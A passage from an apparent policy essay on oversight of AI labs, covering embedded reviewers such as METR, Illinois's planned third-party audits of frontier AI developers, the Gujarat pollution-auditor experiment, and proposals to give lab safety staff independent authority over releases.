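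Reviewers who work beside a team for months may also come to see its risks as the team does. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Before the financial crisis, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York missed the growing dangers. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim of Columbia University to find out why, and he found that they deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Boeing's authorized representatives, whom the company paid, were in a weaker position than these examiners, who had legal backing.

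METR's public criticism of Anthropic suggests that this has not happened there yet. Short assignments reduce the danger, but six weeks may be too little time to understand a lab. Rotating some members of a longer-term team would ensure that it always includes people who are new to the lab, and several organizations with different habits are less likely to all miss the same problems. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures.

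Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the company may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may prohibit copying or note-taking. The lead auditor must sign the findings, but no executive has to. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

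The Illinois General Assembly left two gaps in the audit requirement. First, auditors must check compliance with the section on frameworks and public statements, but the duty to report incidents is in another section, so they would consider incidents mainly because the framework must explain how the company handles them. Second, the state receives only a redacted report, so a regulator cannot see what the company removed and has to trust the auditor, whom the company selected and paid.

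An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much that matters. Factories there used to hire their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund, and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. The auditors became far more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. Judging an AI lab's safety is harder than measuring pollution, and Latham & Watkins expects few firms to be qualified at first, so random assignment might not be practical by 2028. Illinois could at least choose the auditor itself and collect the fee from the lab.

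### Changing targets and giving safety staff authority

All these measures are meant to expose or punish concealment. An easier approach, as in the example of the manager with a failed test, is to stop punishing people for the failure itself. At a lab, that would mean not tying safety testers' bonuses or promotions to a release date. A researcher who finds a dangerous behavior a week before launch could then report it without losing a bonus or promotion. The lab would still have to check the tests, since people who want a model to succeed may overlook a bad result even with no bonus at stake.

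Barkett and colleagues doubt that extra rules and accountability can stop normalization on their own, because people can follow every rule and still drift. They propose that safety staff report to someone outside the chain of command responsible for shipping products, and that they be able to delay a release without that chain overruling them. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing. At Volkswagen, this rule would have required Supervisor B to put his reply in writing, which might have led him to reconsider it.

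They also recommend that labs imagine, before each release, that it has ended in disaster and work out how. Each new model would need its own evidence of safety, regardless of the previous model's record. Imagining the disaster takes little effort and helps counter the kind of reassurance NASA took from each safe return, though a team under pressure can treat it as paperwork.

A lab can easily make its safety team independent on an organization chart, but that independence is also easy to undermine. The plasma company set up a compliance office, and members of that office falsified the logs. Real independence depends on who can dismiss the head of safety, who sets the team's budget and whether anyone has ever used the power to stop a release. The Illinois audit may help, because it must assess whether the senior people responsible for compliance are "empowered". Latham & Watkins advises labs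 to prepare by appointing a chief safety officer, involving the board and documenting how staff escalate incidents. An auditor should also ask for an example of a launch that the safety officer delayed.

Even a safety officer with real authority will struggle if the founder believes a rival is about to overtake the company. A lab that relaxes its schedule alone may lose customers and researchers to one that does not, and its leaders can take back any authority they have given the officer. Limits that apply to every lab, such as those Altman endorsed in November, would reduce this pressure because a lab that reported a problem would fall less far behind its rivals during a delay. They would also give labs something new to hide, because a lab that secretly exceeded them would gain an advantage over the others.
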